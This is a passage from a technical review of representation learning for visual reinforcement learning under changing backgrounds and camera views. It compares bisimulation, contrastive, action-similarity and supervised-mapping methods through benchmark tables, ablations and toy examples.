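The last term measures reward sufficiency. It is highest when the code and the action contain everything in the agent's history that helps predict the reward.

The fraction measures dynamics sufficiency by comparing two predictions of the next code. The dynamics model p uses only the current code and the action. The second network, q, also uses the full history of images, which can include information that the encoder discarded. If q predicts better, the fraction's logarithm is negative on average, and the encoder can raise this average toward zero by keeping the missing information. With a perfect q, the average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if the current code contains everything in the history that helps predict the next code. Freed and colleagues call q the adversary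 because improving it lowers the objective that the other networks are trained to raise. They alternate one update of the adversary with one update of everything else.

Suppose the cart's code records only the best action, so positions 1 and 2 share the code "push right", and the cart is equally often at each. After a push to the right, the next code is "push right" if the cart began at position 1 and "stay" if it began at position 2. The dynamics model can at best give each next code a probability of 0.5. The adversary can use the image to determine the position, so it gives the correct next code a probability of 1. The term is then log 0.5, or −0.69, and it rises to 0 if the code records the position.

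Recording the position and the background also raises it to 0, since a fixed background is easy for both networks to predict. Freed and colleagues say that their theorems don't imply that the encoder discards distractors, because a code that preserves the entire history is also sufficient.

The encoder discards information because of a bottleneck. It outputs 50 numbers, scales them into a vector of length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. A noisy vector of fixed length can carry only a limited amount of information, so any background detail takes up capacity that the task could use. The noise also rules out perfect sufficiency, because any code could in principle have come from any history. But the objective still measures the shortfall, since it equals a constant minus both the information missing from the code and the errors of the dynamics and reward models.

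No theorem covers the bottleneck's effect, so the evidence for it is experimental. Freed and colleagues trained agents to lift a cube with a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes, then found the five nearest codes to each image's code. The share of these neighbours with the same scene as the original image was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the scene would get about 1.1%, so VIBES's codes still contain some trace of the background.

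DreamerV3 nevertheless scored 607 on this task and VIBES 562, a difference within the variation between runs. The scene stayed fixed during each episode, and training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so an agent could do well without being invariant to them. DreamerV3 also had about three times as many learned parameters as VIBES.

### Scores on the Distracting Control Suite

The suite's moving distractors are a harder test. Freed and colleagues used the suite's easy level with all three kinds of distractor at once, and tested on four held-out background videos. The table gives average scores over six tasks after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

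| Method | Mean score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | Run by Freed and colleagues |
| SAC with augmented images (RAD) | 270 ± 55 | Stone and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | Run by Freed and colleagues |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | Run by Freed and colleagues |
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | Run by Freed and colleagues |

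The figures for CURL and CoRe come from the earlier CoRe paper and are averages over ten runs. The figures in the other rows are averages over five. Freed and colleagues didn't rerun CURL or CoRe, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

DBC and HRSSM both use bisimulation, but their scores differ by more than 500 points. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) describe HRSSM in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*. It hides random blocks of the input video and trains the encoder to give the masked sequence the same features as the complete one. Like DBC, it also trains distances between codes to match differences in rewards and predicted next codes, but it does so within a recurrent model based on DreamerV3. Sun and colleagues argue that bisimulation depends heavily on an accurate dynamics model, and that with an approximate one the code can capture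 the task without being compact. They use masking to address this. Because HRSSM combines these methods, we can't tell from its score how much bisimulation contributes.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES without the adversary, and it scored 606, about the same as HRSSM. When they replaced the adversarial objective with image reconstruction, it scored 417. They expect the adversary to matter least when the images show the whole state and the physics is deterministic, because the adversarial term is then a constant.

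Most of VIBES's lead over CoRe comes from one task, reacher-easy, in which an arm has to touch a target that appears in a new place in each episode. VIBES scored 930 on it and CoRe 340, which accounts for 98 points of the 115-point gap between their averages. On the other five tasks, VIBES averaged 655 and CoRe 635. On walker-walk, both CoRe (744) and CURL (678) scored higher than VIBES (574).

### A contrastive method that models dynamics

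CoRe's score shows that the type of loss alone doesn't determine how the methods rank. CURL and CoRe both use InfoNCE, but CoRe's positive pair is an image and a prediction of it rather than two crops of the same image.

CoRe's recurrent network uses its code for the previous moment and the last action to predict the encoding of the next image. When the image arrives, the encoder computes the real encoding. The contrastive loss then trains the network to match each prediction to the right image in a batch of 32 sequences of 32 steps, and each image to the right prediction. CoRe also learns to predict the reward and the action, and it uses the new image to correct its code before SAC chooses an action. The contrastive part resembles the forward objective that Rakelly and colleagues proved sufficient, since the prediction takes the action into account.

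Srivastava and colleagues used the suite's medium level to test which components matter, again with moving distractors and 500,000 steps. All the agents trained on augmented images.

| Agent | Recurrent network | Contrastive loss | Dynamics model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | No | 89 |
| Recurrent SAC | Yes | No | No | 198 |
| CURL | No | Yes | No | 223 |
| Recurrent CURL | Yes | Yes | No | 232 |
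| Recurrent SAC with dynamics | Yes | No | Yes | 244 |
| CoRe with image reconstruction | Yes | No | Yes | 147 |
| CoRe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 480 |

The SAC figure comes from Stone and colleagues. Making CURL recurrent raised its score by 9 points. Adding contrastive prediction to a recurrent agent that already modelled dynamics nearly doubled its score, while adding image reconstruction lowered it. CoRe reached a score of 684 after another 500,000 steps.

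CoRe also benefited more from varied training data. When only the background changed, its average score rose from 665 with two training videos to 855 with 60, while CURL's fell from 593 to 525. PSE, which treats two states as similar if good policies behave similarly in them, averaged 734 with two videos and 719 with 60.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute CoRe's success to the negatives it produces. A recurrent network changes its code only a little at each step, so its predictions for neighbouring moments are similar, and the encoder has to notice small body movements to tell them apart. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that read three stacked frames, scores dropped, even though the batches contained the same neighbouring images.

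They then took all negatives from the same episode as the positive. Performance stayed the same or improved on every task except the reacher. The encoder then tends to drop anything that stays constant during an episode, because all the candidates share it, as in Robinson and colleagues' theorem. That includes fixed scenery, which no one has to list as irrelevant, but it also includes the reacher's target.

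This may also explain CoRe's low reacher score in the main comparison, although its negatives there also came from other episodes. Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES succeeds on reacher because its code must contain everything that predicts the reward, including the target's position. That can't be the whole explanation, because CoRe and HRSSM also learn to predict rewards.

### Does the distance loss do the work?

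Bisimulation methods usually train several things at once, so a good score doesn't show that matching distances helped. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), Tomar, Mishra and colleagues removed the distances and kept only the two predictions that bisimulation requires. Their baseline adds one auxiliary loss to SAC:

L = ( zₜ₊₁ − P̂(zₜ, aₜ) )² + ( rₜ − R̂(P̂(zₜ, aₜ)) )².

P̂ predicts the next code and R̂ predicts the reward from that prediction. The method uses no augmentation, negatives or image reconstruction. On six control tasks with driving videos in the background, it outperformed DBC, whose scores Tomar and colleagues took from the DBC paper. Since DBC without its distance loss is almost the same method, they conclude that the distance loss made DBC worse.

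Training the encoder to predict the next code encourages it to ignore a background that changes unpredictably, but not one that never changes. Training on pairs of images from different times has the same effect.

Both parts of the loss helped, but reward prediction helped more. Without next-code prediction, performance dipped slightly on most tasks. Without reward prediction, the code collapsed to a constant, which makes the next code trivial to predict. The critic still used rewards, but its early estimates were too noisy to prevent the collapse. Replacing the squared error with a contrastive loss helped prevent it, but performance remained far below the baseline with reward prediction.

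A representation can also be tied too closely to the reward. When Tomar and colleagues predicted the reward with a linear function, scores fell significantly. They suggest that the encoder kept little besides what determines the immediate reward, such as the speed of the body's centre of mass, and lost the joint angles needed to choose an action.

Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing five distance-based methods, SAC and DeepMDP on 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images. They added several kinds of distractor, giving 370 combinations in total. DBC did worst overall. RAP, another distance-based method, did best on images, and SimSR did best on numerical observations, where the distractors were random numbers appended to the state. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no distance loss, were competitive in both settings.

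They then added layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's outputs, to the codes on six of the numerical tasks. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each task.

| Method | Distance loss? | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
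| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP gained 426 points and matched SimSR. SimSR already normalises its codes to length 1 and predicts next codes, and it performed much worse without that prediction. Normalisation and next-code prediction together therefore seem to explain most of SimSR's advantage.

Returns alone can't show whether an encoder filters out distractors, so Luo and colleagues also measured a denoising factor,

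DF = (N − P) / (N + P),

where P is the average distance between codes of the same state with different distractors, and N is the average distance between codes of randomly chosen observations. If P is 0.2 and N is 1.0, DF is 0.67. A perfectly invariant encoder that still distinguishes states scores 1.

To isolate the effect of the distance loss, they trained a separate encoder on it alone while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. The distance loss removed some of the distraction, but next-code prediction alone removed more, and combining the two generally brought no further improvement. This experiment covered six tasks with numerical observations, so distances could still help with images, where RAP did best. But RAP also predicts rewards and next codes, and no experiment has yet shown that its distances are responsible for that result.

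### Sparse rewards and unstable distances

The encoder can learn from rewards only when the agent receives them. If the cart has visited only positions 1 and 2, every reward so far is zero, and a constant code matches every DBC target. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) makes this objection to SimSR, whose objective depends entirely on reward. Srivastava and colleagues argue for contrastive prediction on similar grounds, because an image supplies far more information per step than a reward does.

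Tomar and colleagues agree that long stretches without reward can make the code collapse. They tested a remedy on ball-in-cup, where the agent gets no reward until the ball is in the cup. Reconstructing the whole image would bring the distractors back into the code, so they reconstructed only the body and the ball on a black background. This was enough for robust performance, but it requires separating the relevant pixels from the rest, which they call an open problem.

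VIBES scored 844 on ball-in-cup with distractors and DBC scored 99, so some methods that rely on rewards can work even when rewards are sparse. But a random policy can occasionally land the ball in the cup, and these results don't show what would happen in a task where the first reward takes days of exploration to find.

Learned distances can also grow too large. DBC's target for each pair includes the distance between its own predicted next codes, so an overestimate of that distance raises the target, and training can spread the error to other pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true distance can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. DBC-normed uses this kind of limit to rescale its codes. In Luo and colleagues' version, this rescaling is the only difference from DBC, and it raised the average on the six tasks from 226 to 520.

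Some bisimulation methods use a contrastive loss to prevent collapse. In *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) assign observations to clusters according to differences in reward and predicted next code. They train the dynamics model with contrastive predictive coding, because squared-error prediction is prone to collapse. On the Distracting Control Suite, their clusters matched the simulator's physical states increasingly well during training. Clusters from an earlier method that used dynamics without rewards barely improved, probably because the distractors have dynamics of their own.

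### New rewards and new scenes

A representation that keeps only what one reward requires may be useless for another. Freed and colleagues list this as a limitation of VIBES, because the agent must relearn its representation when the reward changes. Large models trained on unlabelled video avoid the problem by keeping much more information, but they need much more data and computing power.

The loss is smaller when the new task depends on the same factors. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation code still works for any new reward that depends only on factors behind the old one. They trained an encoder on walking, froze it, and used it to train agents to stand and to run. An encoder trained on walking wouldn't help a robot pick up objects, because it would have learned to ignore the objects.

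A cart agent that has seen only the grey wall can't use rewards and dynamics to learn how to encode bricks, because it has no images of bricks to compare with the wall. Mahajan and Zhang's Robust Conditional Bisimulation extends the metric to several contexts, but that method also needs training data from more than one context.

Luo and colleagues' results fit this argument. They trained agents with one fixed picture in the background and tested them with another, and all seven methods performed poorly. With video backgrounds, which vary during training, the agents did better on unfamiliar footage, though colour video remained much harder than greyscale.

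## Can the task choose which observations are paired?

InfoNCE works with any list of positive pairs, so an engineer can keep the loss and take the pairs from the agent's behaviour instead of from image edits. Two images then form a positive pair if they call for the same actions, now and later, however different they look. Echchahed and Castro classify contrastive methods and methods based on learned distances separately, but note that some methods combine them. These hybrids are meant to add task information to the contrastive loss that CURL's crops don't provide.

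### Pairs that call for the same actions

The best-known example is policy similarity embeddings (PSEs). Agarwal (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings*, describes the method, which he developed with Pablo Samuel Castro, Marlos Machado and Marc Bellemare. It starts from a distance between states, the policy similarity metric:

d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ · W₁( P\*(· | x), P\*(· | y) ).

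D measures how much the best actions in x and y differ, and P\* gives the next state when the agent follows the best policy π\*. This is the bisimulation metric with the difference in rewards replaced by a difference in actions, and the maximum over all actions replaced by the best policy. The two states can come from different training environments.

For the toy cart, D is 0 if the best pushes match and 1 if they don't, and γ = 0.9. Positions 2 and 4 need opposite pushes, and both then lead to position 3, so the distance between them is 1. A reward-based metric that follows only the best policy would give them a distance of 0. Positions 1 and 2 both need a push to the right but differ on the next step, so the distance between them is 0.9. Two images of the same position with different backgrounds are at distance 0.

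PSEs turn each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, Γ(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/β), where β sets how fast similarity falls off. For an observation y from one environment, the positive x₊ is the observation from another environment with the highest Γ. The loss is

ℓ = −log [ Γ(x₊, y) e^s(x₊, y) / ( Γ(x₊, y) e^s(x₊, y) + Σ (1 − Γ(x₋, y)) e^s(x₋, y) ) ],

where s is the scaled similarity between two codes and the sum runs over the other observations x₋.

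The factor 1 − Γ addresses the false negatives that occur in CURL. Suppose y shows the cart at position 2 in front of the grey wall, the other images show it in front of bricks, and β = 1. The image of position 1 has weight 0.59 in the sum, and the images of positions 3 and 4 each have weight 0.63. A second image of position 2 would have weight 0, so the loss wouldn't push it away.

### The jumping task

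Agarwal reports results on a simple game in which a white block must jump at exactly the right distance from a grey obstacle to avoid hitting it. There are 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which make 286 versions of the task. The agent trains on 18 of them and is tested zero-shot on the other 268. The training versions are spread out in the "wide" layout, close together in the "narrow" layout, and scattered at random in the "random" layout. The table gives the percentage of test versions solved, averaged over 100 runs.

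| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Augmentation | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Augmentation and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Augmentation and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

In the wide layout, adding PSEs to augmentation raises the number of solved versions from about 136 to 233. But PSEs alone do worse than augmentation alone in every layout, so here the task-chosen pairs supplement the engineer's image edits rather than replace them. Adding reward-based bisimulation to augmentation lowers the score every time, probably, Agarwal suggests, because bisimulation gives distant codes to states that require the same behaviour. A plot of the codes supports this. Frames at the same distance from the obstacle cluster together across versions of the task with PSEs, but not with bisimulation or when a squared-error loss replaces the contrastive one.

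This is only partly an observation shift, because raising the floor changes only the image, while moving the obstacle changes the state. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison on unfamiliar background videos, where PSE outscored CURL, is a closer test.

PSEs had extra information in both experiments, because the metric requires a good policy in the training environments, and the representation is supposed to help find one. This requirement is easier to meet under a pure observation shift, because the actions that work in a clean scene also work with any background. A designer with a simulator can train one policy in the clean scene and replay its actions in the others. Ties between actions are a harder problem. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the policy goes left in one scene and right in another, the metric separates two images of the same situation.

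*Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* proposes training the encoder, without reward or an expert, to recognise similar behaviour in pairs of trajectories from the agent's own policies. The paper's reason for avoiding reward is that training an encoder on it can make the encoder overfit. How well this works must depend on what data the agent can collect. Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues report in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* that self-supervised methods which help agents generalise when they gather their own experience perform poorly when the agents learn from a fixed dataset.

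### Two states under two views

Robust Conditional Bisimulation (RCB), the method of Mahajan and Zhang, needs no expert. It uses rewards and a simulator that can draw any stored state again from another camera angle. CURL compares one state under two views, and DBC compares two states under one view. RCB takes two states, i and j, renders both under two contexts, 1 and 2, and compares all four codes. Write yᵢ₁ for the code of state i in context 1, and |·| for the sum of absolute differences. The loss adds three terms:

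- base bisimulation, 0.24 · [ (|yᵢ₁ − yⱼ₁| − T)² + (|yᵢ₂ − yⱼ₂| − T)² ];
- inter-context consistency, 0.32 · [ |yᵢ₁ − yᵢ₂|² + |yⱼ₁ − yⱼ₂|² ];
- cross consistency, 0.24 · [ (|yᵢ₁ − yⱼ₂| − T)² + (|yᵢ₂ − yⱼ₁| − T)² ].

T is DBC's target distance, computed from rewards and predicted next codes.

DBC's loss can be zero even when a camera change shifts the codes. For example, let each code be a single number and let the target distance T be 0.85. In view 1, the codes are 0 for state i and 0.85 for state j. In view 2, the camera has shifted both by 0.3, to 0.3 and 1.15. The distance within each view is 0.85, so the base term is 0, although a policy trained on view 1 would receive the wrong numbers in view 2. The inter-context bracket is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The cross distances are 1.15 and 0.55, each 0.3 off target, so their bracket is also 0.18, and these two terms push the encoder to remove the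 shift.

Mahajan and Zhang tested RCB on five control tasks, three with the walker, one with the cheetah and one with the hopper. Spheres bounced around the scene as distractors, and each episode used a new camera angle between −45° and 45°. They evaluated the agents at −45°, −22.5°, 0°, 22.5° and 45°. RCB learned substantially better policies than its two baselines, DeepMDP and an agent that reconstructs images. Both baselines had the same access to the simulator as RCB, including the extra renderings. DeepMDP often failed to reach a satisfactory score in the time allowed. Mahajan and Zhang attributed this to its lack of a loss that compares contexts.

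All five evaluation angles lie within the training range. In a stricter test, Mahajan and Zhang trained on angles up to 33.75° to either side and tested at ±45°. RCB again did best, but they ran this test on one task, walker-walk, and the test angles were only 11.25° beyond the training range. They report learning curves over five runs for both experiments.

The ablations suggest that the comparisons between contexts matter. Removing the cross term hurt performance more than removing the base term did, and removing the inter-context term hurt it slightly. Removing both the inter-context and cross terms, which leaves something close to DBC trained on several views, caused a large drop. The two terms overlap because matching state i in one view to many other states in another view nearly determines where its own code must lie.

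### What the theorems cover

Mahajan and Zhang also bound how much return a policy can lose when it assumes one context and receives images from another. The bound grows with the product of four quantities, apart from a term for how good the altered actions are on average: the distance between the two contexts, how fast the image changes with the context, how fast the code changes with the image, and how fast the policy changes with the code. It is therefore smaller when the encoder is smooth and the change of angle is small. For a deep network, these rates are hard to measure and can be large.

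Two further theorems cover a simulator that is slightly wrong. If its rewards are off by at most ε_R and its transition probabilities by at most ε_P, any policy's return differs between simulator and reality by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, no reward error and an ε_P of only 0.01, the bound is 99, while the largest possible return is 100. The last theorem adds a term for inaccurate rendering. The bounds show which errors matter, but they are usually too loose to give much assurance before deploying a robot.

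In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) define a bisimulation metric between states of two different decision processes and prove that it is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across processes. They use these properties to derive bounds on policy transfer that are strictly tighter than those from the standard metric.

RCB's practical requirements are harder to relax. The simulator must be able to re-render any stored state, and the encoder needs the camera angle as an input. Mahajan and Zhang hope to detect the angle automatically instead. They suggest that augmented images could replace re-rendered ones where there is no simulator, but an engineer would then have to specify the image edits again.

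The missing baseline is a version of CURL whose positive pair is two camera views of one state. Without it, we can't tell how much of RCB's advantage over DeepMDP comes from rewards and how much from knowing which images show the same state. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) uses the same-state information but not rewards. Its loss lowers the squared distance between codes of the same state under different conditions, and pushes codes of different states apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5. The loss has no counterpart to T, so it requires the same minimum separation for cart positions 1 and 2 as for 1 and 4.

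### Demonstrated actions as the guide

Most of the recent progress with task-chosen pairs comes from imitation learning, where a robot copies demonstrations and the recorded actions show which situations are alike. For every pair of frames, *CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic time warping to compare the 16 actions that follow each frame. This method measures how far apart two sequences are after stretching them to line up. The closest 1% to 2.5% of pairs, depending on the task, become positives, and closer pairs get more weight in an InfoNCE loss.

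The encoders were tested on five simulated manipulation tasks, then on four of them again with a moving camera and one with random colours. The table shows average success rates when each encoder is fine-tuned and used with the same type of policy.

| How pretraining pairs images | Usual scene | Moving camera or random colours |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs (ImageNet labels) | 95% | 35% |
| Two augmented copies of one frame | 93% | 11% |
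| Closeness in time | 96% | 57% |
| Similar future actions (CLASS) | 97% | 85% |

The choice of pairs hardly matters with the usual camera and colours, but it matters a great deal with visual variation, where pairing two augmented copies of the same observation does worse than using no pairs. The row for augmented copies uses BYOL, which has no negatives, so it doesn't test CURL's contrastive loss.

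On three real tasks, with the camera moved after every demonstration, CLASS completed 60% of trials on average, compared with 5% for the ImageNet encoder. However, both the simulated and the real policies had trained on varied views or colours, and performance fell sharply when the camera was outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes misses the mug and carries on to the rack with its gripper closed and empty. Good demonstrations contain few if any frames in which the gripper is empty and needs to go back, so training on the similarity of actions does little to make the encoder record whether the mug is there.

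The same idea is also useful beyond observation shift. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) brings together transitions that similar action sequences can achieve, so that an agent can reuse its skills.

### The strongest recent result

*Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) compares changes between images rather than the images themselves. Its method, VILA, has five steps.

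1. Encode two frames from the same camera, up to ten steps apart.
2. Use an inverse model to summarise the change between them as a latent action of 128 numbers.
3. Train a forward model to predict the later frame's features from the earlier features and the latent action.
4. Train latent actions with a weighted InfoNCE loss, in which pairs get more weight the more closely the robot's real actions match. A second loss aligns the similarities between latent actions with those between real action sequences.
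5. Train a network to predict the latent action from the current image alone, and use that network as the policy's encoder.

When two cameras film the same movement, the actions are identical, so those pairs of observations get the largest weight. A static background does not change between frames, so the latent action is less likely to encode it.

Jeong and colleagues rendered each demonstration from 25 cameras spread over 180° around the scene, trained on ten of them, and tested on the other fifteen. The table shows success rates from the unseen cameras.

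| Task | ImageNet encoder | CLASS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 77.0% | 65.0% | 94.7% |
| Fit a square nut | 8.7% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Stack three blocks | 23.7% | 10.4% | 53.7% |
| Load a coffee machine | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| Put away a mug | 9.7% | 6.4% | 27.9% |

VILA scores highest on every task, though three of its scores are below 30%. On two real-robot tasks with unseen views, it succeeded in 63% and 85% of trials, compared with 13% and 0% for the best baseline. The training views for those tasks came from a network that synthesises new camera angles, so some of the robustness may be due to that network, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

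CLASS does worse than the ordinary ImageNet encoder on three of the five tasks and ties on one, whereas its own paper reports very different results. The new camera angles probably don't fully explain this, because on stacking CLASS reached 30% even from cameras it had trained on, while the ImageNet encoder reached 64%. The images here were only 64×64 pixels, and the training settings also differed from those in the CLASS paper.

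An ablation on the lifting task comes close to the comparison that RCB lacks.

| Training loss | Success from unseen cameras |
|---|---|
| Predicting later features only | 79.5% |
| Adding InfoNCE, with views of the same transition as positives | 90.0% |
| Weighting that InfoNCE by similarity of actions | 91.7% |
| Adding the loss on overall similarity (full VILA) | 94.7% |
| Also predicting the real actions directly | 86.7% |

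Of the 15.2-point gain, 10.5 points come from knowing which frames show the same movement from different cameras. Using actions to grade the other pairs adds 1.7 points, which is no more than the sampling error in a score from 300 trials (about 1.7 points). The loss on overall similarity adds the remaining 3.0 points. On this easy task, then, matching camera views helps more than using the task to choose pairs. Jeong and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation on the harder tasks, where actions might matter more.

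### Choosing pairs by return

Reinforcement learning agents usually have no demonstrations, but they can use returns to choose pairs. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) looks for observations with similar features that led to different returns, since whatever distinguishes them probably matters. For each observation, it finds the 16 nearest neighbours in a store of past features, then takes a positive from those with higher returns and a negative from those with lower returns. The resulting loss trains a small attention module, which weights one oval region of the image, but does not train the encoder.

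On robot manipulation tasks, this method reached the same performance with up to 2.52 times less experience. Some tasks included clutter, but the agents trained with that clutter, so the experiments measure learning speed more than robustness to a new scene. The method also needs returns that vary, so it has nothing to contrast if the agent has never succeeded.

An earlier method, RCRL, treats observations with similar returns as positives. Lee, Chuang and colleagues object that in manipulation tasks, very different situations often have identical rewards. The toy cart has the same problem at positions 2 and 4.

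### What the engineer has to supply instead

With these methods, the engineer doesn't have to guess which image edits are harmless. For example, the policy similarity metric would keep the red and green lamps above the cart's track distinct, whereas colour distortion merges them. But someone has to supply good actions, informative rewards or matched renderings, and mistakes in these carry over into the learned representation. CLASS doesn't address poor demonstrations, and comparing all the action sequences in advance takes time that grows with the square of the dataset's size.

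Matched renderings also bring back some of the original guesswork about what will vary. An engineer who chooses ten cameras has assumed that viewpoint will change, and VILA's experiments provide little evidence about changes in lighting or backgrounds.

Knowing which images show the same moment helped most in these experiments, and that information is easiest to get from a simulator. But a simulator that can render any state from any angle also has the objects' positions, and could supply those directly to the encoder as labels.

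## How does supervised mapping to a predefined space work?

Supervised mapping uses labels of this kind. An engineer chooses the code for each state in advance, and a network g, which replaces the encoder φ, learns to produce that code from images. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a target T(s) that depends only on the state. For the toy cart, T(s) could be the position, a number from 1 to 4.
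2. Collect observations f(s, θ) of many states in many contexts θ, and label each one with T(s).
3. Train g to minimise the average squared error, E[ ‖g(f(s, θ)) − T(s)‖² ].
4. Give g's output to a policy that has learned to act on T(s), or on g's estimates of it.

Common targets include object positions, standard renderings and segmentation maps, and a trained policy's own features also fit the definition. A segmentation map assigns every pixel to a category, so training uses a classification loss instead of squared error. The labels are often privileged information, such as object positions, which a simulator stores but a robot in a kitchen doesn't.

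### Why the code is invariant

The target doesn't depend on θ, so it is the same for every view of a state. The cart at position 2 appears in four images, one per background, and all four have the label 2. A network with no error on these images must give all four the same code. Encoding the background lowered the loss with CURL's plain crops, but here it can't lower the loss once the network encodes the position.

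Supervised mapping needs no negative examples, because a constant output fits the labels badly. If the cart is equally often at each position, the best constant output is 2.5, with an average squared error of 1.25, while the correct mapping has an error of 0. Training can still get stuck near a constant output. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate objects on a table. Training often reached a local optimum where the network placed every object at the table's centre. A learning rate about ten times lower than usual helped them avoid this.

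Supervised mapping still needs the block assumption, even with labels. With squared error, the best output for an ambiguous image is the average target of the states that could have produced it. If the mirrored camera makes positions 1 and 4 look identical and both are equally common, g will output 2.5, a position the cart never occupies.

Labels also give the network no information about contexts missing from its training images, such as bricks if it was trained only on the grey wall. The method therefore needs many varied labelled images, and most of the work described below went into getting them.

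Sufficiency is the engineer's responsibility, because even a perfect mapping can't supply information that the target leaves out.

### What an error costs

Real mappings make errors, but the effect of these errors on a smooth policy is bounded. Suppose g's output is always within ε of the target, and moving the policy's input by a distance δ changes its action probabilities by at most Lδ in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Echchahed and Castro list this kind of smoothness, called Lipschitz continuity, among the properties of a good representation. The mapping error then changes the action probabilities by at most Lε at each step.

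Now compare an agent that reads the exact target with one that reads g's output, both starting from the same state. Their random choices can be matched up so that, at each step, they pick different actions with probability at most Lε. Until they first differ, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a first difference at step t can change the return by at most γᵗR/(1 − γ), the value of everything still to come. Adding up over all steps gives

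change in return ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · Lε · R/(1 − γ) = LεR/(1 − γ)².

With L = 0.5, ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the same error could reduce the return by up to 50, out of a maximum of 100, so long-horizon tasks need a much more accurate mapping.

The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that a single different action can ruin every later step, whereas the cart would recover from one wrong push within a couple of steps. No finite L exists for a policy that switches abruptly between actions. For example, if the cart's policy rounds g's output to the nearest position, errors below 0.5 have no effect, but larger ones can reverse the push.

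The same argument works if ε is the average error over the images the agent sees in deployment, with later steps weighted less. A few labelled test images are enough to estimate that average, unlike the worst-case error in the bisimulation bound. But training minimises the error on training images, and the bound is useful only if the error stays small after the shift.

### Object positions from randomised renderings

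Tobin and colleagues generated their labelled images by domain randomisation, which gives each simulated training scene a random appearance. If the appearances vary enough, a real photograph may fall within the range the network has learned to handle. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from data augmentation, which can only edit an image after the simulator has rendered it. Randomisation changes the simulator's settings, so it can move the camera or the lights and still produce correct labels.

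Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone and a cube. The network took a single image of 224×224 pixels and output the object's three coordinates, though it only had to learn two because the table's height was fixed. Every training scene had random object positions and lights, and up to ten distractor objects. The camera moved within a box of 10×5×10 cm around its usual place. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. The object's own colour was also random, so the network could identify it only by its shape and size.

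They then tested the mapping on 480 real photographs of objects placed on a measured grid. The average error was about 1.5 cm, three to five times the 0.3 to 0.5 cm error on simulated images. This was still accurate enough for grasping. A robot that passed the estimates to standard motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. The robot used no reinforcement learning, since any controller that can act on positions can use the mapping.

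The table shows the average error on real photographs, in centimetres, when they left out one part of the randomisation.

| Training images | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractor objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The detector trained without distractors was almost as accurate on a lone object as the one trained with them, but its error in clutter was four times as large. As with contrastive pairs, the engineer has to anticipate what will vary, but a simulator can vary far more things than an image edit can.

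The number of textures affected accuracy more than the number of object positions did. Accuracy fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, a detector trained on 1,000 images did about as well as one trained on 10,000. With enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one already trained on real photographs, although Tobin and colleagues had expected to need that pretraining.

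Realistic textures in simulation may help. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) chose randomisation settings before training a policy by measuring the error in locating a cube in real scenes. High-quality material textures gave much lower errors than computer-generated patterns. A detector trained only on simulated images also did better than one trained on a limited set of real images.

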